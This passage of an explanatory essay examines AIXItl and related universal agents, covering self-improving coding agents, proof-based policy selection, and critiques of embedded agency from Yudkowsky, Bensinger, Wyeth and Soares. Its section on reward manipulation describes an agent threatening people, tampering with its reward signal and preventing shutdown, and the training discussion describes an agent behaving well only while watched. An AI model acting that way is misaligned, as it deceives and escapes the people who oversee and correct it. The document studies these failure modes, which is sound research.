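The system starts with a single agent, a language model with two simple tools. In each iteration, an agent examines the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature, and edits its own code to add it. The system tests the new version and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. Any agent in the archive can become the next parent, though the system favours agents with high scores and few offspring.

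In 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had acquired more precise editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best. The improvements also carried over to a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19.0% on SWE-bench with the original agent and 59.5% with the improved one. Neither the language models nor the procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive changed.

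Two of the versions leading to the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. A Gödel machine could have made such a change only with a proof that it would lead to better results later. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates each agent by how productive all its descendants are. This rating is closer to the comparison in the target theorem.

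Test results can overstate a program's value, which AIXItl's proofs are meant to prevent. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Chance alone can easily shift a score on 50 tasks by six or seven percentage points, and the highest of many such scores has usually been raised by chance.

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) deal with this by separating the search for changes from their confirmation. Each change needs a statistical certificate of improvement, and the chances of error across all changes must add up to no more than a fixed limit. With a limit of 5%, for instance, the system could allow 2.5% for the first change, 1.25% for the second, and so on. AIXItl cannot easily use such certificates, because VA(p) covers every history, including those that no test samples.

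### Giving the search a head start

Levin search has the same kind of exponential factor as AIXItl, and researchers made it practical by building knowledge into it. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a version, OOPS, that reuses its earlier solutions. Schmidhuber tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 30 disks this takes more than a billion moves, but a short recursive program can generate the moves for any number of disks.

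At first, OOPS could not solve the Hanoi puzzle for more than three disks within a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then gave it 30 easier tasks, each requiring a number of ones followed by the same number of twos. It found a recursive program for these in about seven hours. Within another three days it found a general Hanoi program of ten instructions, and it completed all the tasks, up to 30 disks, in about four days altogether.

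The Hanoi program begins by raising the probabilities of the instructions in the earlier solution, which made the rest of the program about 1,000 times faster to find. That speedup is equivalent to shortening the program by about ten bits. Schmidhuber also helped OOPS by supplying an instruction for moving a disk and making some useful instructions more likely from the start.

Schmidhuber proposes using OOPS inside the Gödel machine. OOPS would spend half its time on proof-writing programs that build on the most recent successful one. The same idea could speed up AIXItl's setup, because proofs of VA(p) for similar programs would share many steps.

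In *Towards Practical Universal Search*, Schaul and Schmidhuber build in much more knowledge. They apply Levin search to satisfiability problems, which ask whether some combination of true and false makes a logical formula true. Their "programs" are two existing solvers. One is fast when a solution exists but never stops when there is none, and the other is slower but handles both cases. The search gives a third of its time to the slower solver, a third to one run of the faster solver, and the rest to further runs of the faster solver with different random choices. Because each solver gets at least a third of the time, the combination never takes more than three times as long as the better one. They tested it on 100 formulas, half of which had no solution.

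Schaul and Schmidhuber describe an unavoidable trade-off in which a more general programming language causes a greater slowdown. AIXItl faces the same trade-off in every cycle. If its language had powerful planning and learning methods built in, a useful policy program might fit into 20 bits, and AIXItl would have to run only about a million programs. But its guarantee would cover only short combinations of those methods, and much of the intelligence would come from whoever chose them.

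### AI theorem provers

AI systems now prove research-level theorems and often write the proofs in Lean. According to *AIProver* (2026), a small, trusted part of Lean called the kernel checks every proof. In 2006, it was still reasonable to object that AI systems could not prove nontrivial theorems without human help at crucial points, and Schmidhuber responds to this objection in a list of frequently asked questions.

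OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication from November 2026 is one example. Another from the same month is *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026). AI agents found its constructions and proofs and formalized the whole argument in Lean, except for some comparisons that rest on other people's results. The human author chose the questions and checked the main definitions and statements.

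Progress has been fast. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses OpenAI's proof of a theorem about quantum games that Yuen had left open in 2016. GPT-5.5 had made little progress on the problem when Yuen tried it about a month earlier.

Blind search could never find such proofs in practice. AIXItl could use an AI prover without trusting it, because the kernel would reject any faulty proof. People would still have to check that the formal definition of V was the intended one. Lean cannot do this for them, as *AIProver* points out about formal versions of informal mathematics in general. But they would have to check it only once, because VA(p) uses the same definition for every program p.

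### What a proof of VA(p) would have to contain

VA(p) most resembles the statements in software verification, where one proves that a program meets its specification on every input. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) explains that verified software is still rare because experts have had to write the proofs by hand. AI provers may change this. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that people increasingly use Lean to verify code as well as mathematics.

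The unusual part of VA(p) is V. To show that V is at least as high as a claim w after a given history, a proof can use a finite list of environment programs, as described earlier. It has to establish that:

- these programs are all different, and have certain lengths;
- each of them is consistent with the history;
- each of them returns at least a certain total reward by the horizon if p chooses the actions;
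- these rewards, each multiplied by the weight of its program, add up to at least w.

If a policy program calculates its claimed values directly, proving VA(p) is a fairly ordinary verification problem. The proof must show that the program simulates environments correctly, never counts one twice, and rounds its totals down. Current AI provers can probably handle this, because the proof concerns a small interpreter and a loop that adds numbers.

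High claims are harder to justify, because a policy program has time to simulate only a few environments. A proof that covers many environments at once can sometimes help. Suppose the earlier game of removing one, two or three matches at a time starts with 401 matches. A policy program can win by removing one match and then answering every move of x matches with 4 − x. Suppose also that the rules of the game take up 200 bits, that a win gives a reward of 1, and that each environment program consists of these rules and a list of the opponent's 100 moves. There are 3^100 (about 5 × 10^47) such lists, so the policy program cannot simulate them all. But a short proof by induction shows that it always leaves a multiple of four matches, and therefore beats every one of these opponents. With a suitable code for the moves, the weights of all these environment programs add up to 2^(−200), and the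 policy program can claim all of this at the start.

Nobody knows a comparable argument for chess. Nobody has proved that any practical chess program at least draws against every opponent, so most of a program's provable claim would have to come from the particular opponents it had time to simulate. For a neural network that learned to play from examples, a prover would need a general reason why the network's moves are good, and there may not be a short one.

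A policy program could also look for such arguments itself in each cycle, but it would then have to contain a good prover. AI provers rely on neural networks that can have many billions of parameters. At eight bits each, even one billion parameters take 8 billion bits. If l were large enough to allow a program of that size, AIXItl might have to run up to about 2^(8 billion) programs in every cycle.

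## Would AIXItl act intelligently in the physical world if computing were free?

Free computing would not guarantee that AIXItl acts intelligently in the physical world. Hutter's model places the agent outside its environment, so the environment can affect AIXItl only by sending it percepts, but a physical computer can also be broken, inspected, copied or reprogrammed. Critics have argued since at least 2003 that AIXItl would fail in such cases. Some of their arguments hold, but others apply only to AIXI or to the weighted-majority version.

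They dispute Hutter's strong reading of the optimality theorem, that AIXItl solves any AI problem with a computable solution. Hutter concluded that this reduces AI to "(mere) computational questions". A message in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a set of mailing-list excerpts on Hutter's website, similarly says that AIXItl is provably as intelligent as any program up to a given length, apart from constant factors. The message omits the requirement that the program justify its claimed values.

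To test the strong reading, suppose a computer could do any finite number of steps instantly. We could then set t, l and l_P as high as we liked, and AIXItl's enormous setup computation would no longer matter.

### Yudkowsky's three objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made three objections on the blog Overcoming Bias when a commenter there wrote that AIXItl would give us a working AI if we had enough computing time:

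- AIXI and AIXItl will at some point drop an anvil on their own heads to see what happens, because they cannot conceive of an outside event changing their own computations.
- A world with enough computing power to run AIXItl would also contain other programs of similar size, which AIXItl could not model.
- AIXItl contains a "magical part", the theorem prover that shows that policies never promise more than they deliver.

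The discussion later moved to LessWrong, where Cole Wyeth, who has written papers on universal agents with Hutter, replied to each of them.

Wyeth accepts that AIXItl outperforms only programs with a suitable proof, but sees nothing magical in this. If computing is free, the objection is much weaker, because blind search finds every proof within the length limit. The remaining problem is that VA(p) is a statement about a mathematical model in which p's chosen actions always reach the environment, so a proof of it gives no assurance about a physical machine in which a loose wire can block those actions.

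Wyeth calls the objection about modelling "very likely false". An agent that cannot predict something exactly can treat it as random. Suppose another computer in the room runs a calculation too long for the agent to reproduce, and shows a 1 on three days out of four. A short model that predicts a 1 with 75% probability is still useful. Wyeth concedes that the world would contain much that is hard to compute, possibly including other approximations of AIXI. AIXItl might therefore never dominate that world, but it could still be a working AI.

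This reply is weaker when the other computer is an opponent. Suppose AIXItl gets a reward of 1 whenever its choice of heads or tails matches the opponent's, and the opponent wants to avoid a match. If computing is free for everyone, the opponent can run a copy of AIXItl on the same history and choose the other side. AIXItl is deterministic, so it loses every round, while a player who tosses a coin wins half of them. Raising AIXItl's limits doesn't help if the opponent can raise the copy's limits too.

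### The anvil

Yudkowsky is right that no environment program can change p, the policy program whose value V measures. V also assumes that p keeps choosing actions until the horizon. But an environment program can simulate a robot in a room, treat p's actions as the robot's movements, and ignore them once an anvil has crushed the robot. It might then return blank images and no reward, or nothing at all. Either way, p receives no further reward, so AIXI can represent the practical consequences of its own destruction.

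Whether AIXI would expect those consequences depends on the lengths of the programs that match its history. Suppose 1,000 cycles remain and two environment programs match. In both, the agent earns 0.5 per cycle if it leaves the anvil alone. Dropping the anvil ends all reward in program A but brings a reward of 1 in every later cycle in program B. Leaving it alone is therefore worth 500 in both programs, while dropping it is worth nothing in A and 1,000 in B. Shorter programs get more weight, so AIXI drops the anvil only if B is shorter than A. If B is 10 bits longer, the expected reward for leaving the anvil alone is about 500 times that for dropping it.

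*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) argues that programs like A will usually be longer, because a program seems to need an extra rule to predict an end to the agent's experiences. The agent has never experienced its own destruction, so a program without that rule fits the past just as well. The essay is a dialogue between Bensinger, who presents Yudkowsky's arguments along with some new ones, and a fictional defender of AIXI.

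Several readers disputed this in the comments, arguing that any program that predicts the agent's percepts by simulating physics must specify where in the simulated world they come from, such as the voltage on a certain wire. When the simulated anvil cuts the wire, the voltage drops to zero without any extra rule. For the percepts to continue as before, the program would need an exception to its own physics. Wyeth adds that AIXI's mixture already includes programs that stop producing output, and that these can be the most plausible.

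If the agent has seen enough of the world for a physical model to outweigh its rivals, the readers' argument seems stronger. A new agent has no such model, and whether it drops the anvil may depend on which programs happen to be shorter. Wyeth's reply to Yudkowsky is similarly cautious. We can't assume that AIXI would learn to protect itself, but nobody has proved that it would destroy itself.

AIXItl has a further problem when t is limited. If program A is a detailed physical simulation that takes too long to run, and B is crude but fast, policy programs may be able to count only B in their claims. Dropping the anvil then wins by 1,000 to 500, even if A has far more weight. Free computing removes this problem, since we can raise t until A can finish in time.

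Yudkowsky also said that the mathematics of AIXI assumes the agent can always recover what it loses. Some of the results about how well AIXI learns need such an assumption, but the definitions of AIXI and AIXItl do not, and neither does Hutter's optimality theorem. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck for good. An agent with a correct model of the game can foresee this and avoid it, but one that has to learn by trying may lose the level.

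### Can training solve the problem?

Hutter concluded that a mortal robot needs help and cannot start from scratch. A robot that earns reward for its work has a reason to maintain itself, because damage reduces its reward. But it may work perfectly until its battery is almost empty and then stop for good, before it has had time to learn about recharging. Animals survive their early lives thanks to reflexes, innate behaviour, internal rewards such as pain, and protection during childhood, and Hutter thought that robots could use the same solutions.

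Bensinger doubts that rewards and punishments are enough. Suppose a trainer punishes the agent slightly whenever it approaches a cliff:

- The agent learns what the trainer considers dangerous, so it may not avoid a danger that the trainer overlooks.
- It has experienced only small punishments, so it may still think a large reward at the bottom is worth the risk.
- It may notice that the punishments come only when the trainer's hand is near the button, and go to the edge when the trainer is away.

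A commenter on Bensinger's essay suggested a case in which the agent could learn about destruction more directly. The agent runs on several machines in different places, which share their data. When one machine breaks, the agent can no longer see or act there. If this reduces its reward, it can learn to protect the machines, and perhaps infer what would happen if it lost the last one. Bensinger worries that in a similar case AIXI would regard its own hardware as a useful tool and experiment on it more freely than on something it took to be itself.

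Wyeth has discussed the anvil problem with Hutter and reports in a comment on the essay that Hutter doesn't expect it to matter in practice. An agent with a camera can watch its hand write and can read the words it has written. It will learn a model of its body this way, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions.

Another proposal is to build self-preservation into the prior, so that all future reward is zero unless certain parts of the physical world survive. Wyeth considers this very hard to express mathematically. Someone would have to specify which parts must survive and what it means for them to survive, and AIXI doesn't even assume our laws of physics.

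### Agents that manipulate their rewards

An agent that protects itself may still not do what its designers want. Hutter warned that a sufficiently intelligent agent might increase its reward by manipulating or threatening the people who give it, a problem he thought applied to any intelligence superior to ours. If there are no people to manipulate, AIXI might tamper with the reward signal directly. Hutter thought it would probably avoid this, much as most people avoid hard drugs, because tampering is unlikely to help it survive in the long term.

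Whether AIXItl would gain by tampering with its reward signal depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose honest work gives a reward of 0.5 per cycle for the remaining 1,000 cycles, and control of the signal gives 1 per cycle until someone switches the agent off. Tampering gives more total reward if the agent can expect to keep control for over 500 cycles. The agent would then also have a reason to stop people from switching it off. V includes only the rewards that arrive, so honest work has no extra value under the definition.

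The same applies to AIXItl if a policy program can justify the higher claim. VA(p) prevents a program from exaggerating how much reward its plan will bring, but doesn't test whether the designers would approve of the plan. One critic of Hutter's remark replied on LessWrong that if all pure reinforcement learners have this problem, that is a reason not to build them.

### Is AIXItl in its own hypothesis space?

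Bensinger writes that AIXItl is not in its own hypothesis space, and so could never fully understand an identical agent. This is true of the weighted-majority version, whose hypotheses are limited to models that run in time t. In the earlier example with t = 1,000 steps and a five-cycle horizon, the planner took 3.4 × 10^13 steps to choose one action, so a model that contained such a planner would far exceed the limit.

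Length is less of an obstacle than claimed, because both agents are short programs even when their limits are large. The weighted-majority version may also be able to predict a copy without containing one. For example, if the copy always goes left, a model that always predicts "left" is sufficient.

The claim is wrong for the proof-based AIXItl. Its values still come from ξ, which includes every environment program. Because AIXItl is an ordinary program that finishes its work in every cycle, some of these environment programs contain a complete copy of it, with the same limits, and each has positive weight. By contrast, no program in ξ can contain AIXI, which is not computable. AIXItl still cannot be one of its own policy programs, as explained earlier, but this restricts which policies it can follow, not which environments ξ includes.

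In a world that contains a copy of AIXItl, the limits l and t restrict how much reward a policy program can justify. The copy takes about 2^l × t steps per cycle, so a policy program limited to t steps per cycle cannot run it. Free computing does not help, because raising t increases the number of steps the copy takes by the same factor. AIXItl can simulate only versions of itself with much lower limits.

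A policy program can sometimes avoid the simulation. If an action earns at least 1 whatever the copy does, a short proof can show this, and the program can count the 1 without computing the copy's move.

Any accurate model of a physical AIXItl's computer would also contain a copy of sorts of the agent. *AIXI and Existential Despair* argues that this could make a physical approximation of AIXI doubt that its decisions have any effect and begin to behave erratically. Two environment programs could simulate the same room. One reads the agent's action and feeds it into the simulated robot. The other also simulates the computer inside the robot and works out the action itself, so it never needs to read the agent's choice. Both predict the same percepts, so no observation can distinguish them.

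The program that ignores the agent's choice gives every action the same value, so only the programs that read the choice affect which action AIXI prefers. The agent behaves sensibly if the ordinary simulation outweighs the rest of these, but it may behave strangely if some strange program has more weight.

Even a reward that is the same for every action can affect what AIXItl does, because AIXItl compares the total rewards that policy programs prove they will earn. Suppose one program proves that it will earn 500 in the simulation that ignores its choices and 2 in the ordinary one. Another program takes a better action, worth 3 in the ordinary simulation, but proves nothing about the simulation that ignores its choices, so it can claim at most 3. AIXItl follows the first program, which claims 502, unless a third program takes the better action and also proves that it will earn the 500.

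### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

In 2003, Yudkowsky told an AI mailing list that there were physically realisable problems that humans could solve easily but AIXI could not. The researcher Shane Legg guessed that he meant statements like Gödel's, which are true but unprovable in a given system. Yudkowsky said no, and that he expected AIXItl to recognise those better than humans do. He was thinking of games against a copy of oneself, where he believed AIXItl would not account for the symmetry.

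The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIXItl cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| AIXItl defects | 5 | 1 |

The numbers are AIXItl's rewards, and swapping the two players' moves gives the other player's rewards. Two identical copies of AIXItl with identical histories always make the same move, so each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

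The first case is a single round in which the only environment program left contains a full copy of AIXItl. The program computes the copy's move without reading the agent's. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. A policy program that defects can claim a reward of 1 without running the copy, since it will get at least that. One that cooperates can claim only 0 unless it proves that the copy will cooperate too, and a defector could use the same proof to claim 5. AIXItl therefore defects, its copy does the same, and each earns 1.

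So the objection holds in this case, but AIXItl defects because V treats the copy's move as fixed when comparing AIXItl's options, not because AIXItl fails to represent the copy. A human who reasons that "we will both do the same thing, so I should cooperate" uses a different decision rule, and philosophers disagree about which rule is correct. One LessWrong commenter accused Yudkowsky of judging agents by a cherry-picked set of games, and another replied that the prisoner's dilemma is the standard introduction to problems of cooperation.

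In repeated games, AIXItl may instead cooperate with its copy. The copies always match, so their history also fits a very short environment program in which the other player makes the same move as AIXItl. Against this "mirror", cooperation earns 3 and defection earns 1. The mirror program and the program containing a real copy predict the same percepts along the actual history, so their relative weights depend only on their lengths, and the mirror program is far shorter. If it takes 20 bits and the other takes 5,000, the mirror program dominates and AIXItl cooperates.

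The copies may first have to end a run of mutual defection, which also fits the hypothesis that the other player always defects. Suppose the always-defect program is 2 bits shorter than the mirror program, so it has four times the weight. With one round left, cooperating is worth 1 × 3 + 4 × 0 = 3 and defecting is worth 1 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 5, so AIXItl defects.

With ten rounds left, the agent can cooperate once and then keep cooperating only if the other player also cooperated. This earns 30 against the mirror and 9 against the constant defector, for a weighted total of 30 + 4 × 9 = 66. Defecting in every round earns 10 against either, for a weighted total of 10 + 4 × 10 = 50. A policy program can easily run both small models, so it can justify the higher claim. The two copies try cooperating in the same round, which rules out constant defection. A model in which the other player has switched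 to cooperating regardless would favour defection again, but it has to specify when the switch happened, which makes it a longer program.

All this requires the two robots to have identical histories. If their cameras show them different things, they may choose different moves, and a single mismatch eliminates the mirror program.

Proof search can also support cooperation in a single round if the players can read each other's source code. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that base their moves on proofs about the opponent. The simplest kind cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. When two such programs meet, a proof that both cooperate would cause both to cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove this implication can also prove that both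 cooperate. AIXItl searches for proofs about its policy programs' claims, and has no rule that makes its move depend on a proof about the other player's move.

### Changing one's own program

Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, gave an example in which AIXItl's problem is its own source code. In Botworld, a simulated grid, robots move about, carry cargo and run programs. One robot, Rob, has cargo worth $1, and another, Omega, has cargo worth $100. Omega will trade if Rob commits to the trade in advance. To check this, Omega reads the first eight registers of Rob's memory, which must contain a simple program that will drop Rob's cargo in the next step and do nothing else.

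A short, fixed program can pass the check and collect the $100 within five steps. Rob cannot do this with AIXItl, however high the limits are and however often the game repeats, because AIXItl controls the register that holds Rob's next action but not the registers that hold its own program. AIXI would also fail, even in a world that could run it.

This doesn't contradict the optimality theorem. The theorem compares programs by the claims they output with their actions, whereas the winning program succeeds because of how it is written. Omega would refuse to trade with AIXItl even if it output exactly the same actions. Wyeth points out in the comments that Soares overstates the theorem when he describes AIXItl as meant to be superior to every program within its limits.

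Other commenters blamed the connection between AIXItl and the robot, since a robot whose wiring prevents it from turning right will fail at some tasks with any program. One of them proposed having AIXItl output a complete new program for the robot. That program would run for a while, in a language where every program finishes, and then a protected backup would restore AIXItl. With this design, AIXItl could learn to write the program that Omega wants to see, as long as the backup is somewhere Omega doesn't check.

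The design works only because the agent can't reach the backup. Soares had considered letting AIXItl overwrite its own code, but objected that it would stop being AIXItl after the first change, and that we could no longer be sure it had a model of its environment. Another commenter expected such an agent to replace itself with something useless long before it learned what it was doing. Wyeth thought a simple patch might be enough, such as an approximation of AIXI that chooses the "thoughts" of a lower-level agent.

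In Soares's other example, Rob can cooperate with Omega or exploit it, but needs a long calculation to find out how to exploit it. If both cooperate, each earns 2. If Rob exploits a cooperative Omega, Rob earns 3 and Omega nothing. If Omega defects, each earns 1. Omega can feel the heat of Rob's computer without reading any code, and defects whenever the computer warms up. AIXItl runs its whole list of programs in every cycle, so its computer is always hot and it earns 1. A simpler agent could keep its computer cool, cooperate and earn 2.

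In this case, the result depends on what "free" means. If computing takes no time but gives off heat, AIXItl still earns 1. If it gives off no heat either, Omega notices nothing, and AIXItl can earn 3.

### Agents that are part of their world

Researchers have since tried to make these objections precise or to design agents that avoid them. Their results concern AIXI and its variants, and do not necessarily hold for AIXItl.

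*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies "joint AIXI", an agent that treats its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts. Joint AIXI's environment programs predict both actions and percepts, whereas AIXI's take the actions as given and predict only the percepts. Each action joint AIXI takes is therefore evidence about which program is correct.

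This changes the single-round prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two programs have equal weight, one predicting that both players cooperate and the other that both defect. When joint AIXI considers cooperating, only the first program remains and the expected reward is 3; when it considers defecting, only the second remains and the expected reward is 1, so it cooperates. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Work on embedded universal agents from November 2025 also applies self-prediction to agents that reason about others running similar algorithms.

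However, joint AIXI can fail to learn very simple environments, such as one where each percept repeats the agent's last action. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some action sequences in this environment, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the whole sequence of correct percepts tends to zero, while AIXI's own mixture always assigns it at least some fixed positive probability. If joint AIXI rescales its predictions at every step so that they add up to one, it learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions.

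The harmful action sequences are not computable, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one itself, so they leave open whether it would behave well in practice. Another open question is whether the rescaled version also learns environments that involve chance.

AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its mixture, so two AIXIs cannot model each other exactly. Researchers at MIRI addressed this by giving the agent and its environment access to the same reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle.

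Such questions can easily lead to a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes or no would be wrong. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction because it is allowed to answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

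An AIXI that uses a reflective oracle can include itself and its copies among its hypotheses. In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein found a reflective oracle that is limit computable, so reflective AIXI has an anytime algorithm that uses random choices. No one has shown as much for exact AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They think its main limitation is its unlimited use of computing power, which makes it unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. Representing a copy exactly also doesn't lead to cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if the agent still treats the copy's move as fixed.

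Wyeth and Hutter also discuss Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment and plans only one step ahead. In the most extreme proposal, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, the agent is only a set of bits on the environment's tape. This model seems to capture every problem in this section, but Wyeth and Hutter are not convinced that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

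The environment can also interfere with an agent's memory. Orseau and Ring (2012) show in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that in some environments of this kind, only an agent that acts at random can be optimal. A well-known puzzle illustrates why with a driver on a road with two identical junctions, who can't remember the first on reaching the second. Turning off at the first earns 0, turning off at the second earns 4, and passing both earns 1. A driver who always does the same thing earns at most 1, while one who drives on with a probability of 2/3 at each junction earns 4/3 on average.

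If someone restored AIXItl's memory to an earlier state, it would run the same programs on the same history and take the same action again. More computing power would not change this, because the erased information would no longer be in the machine.
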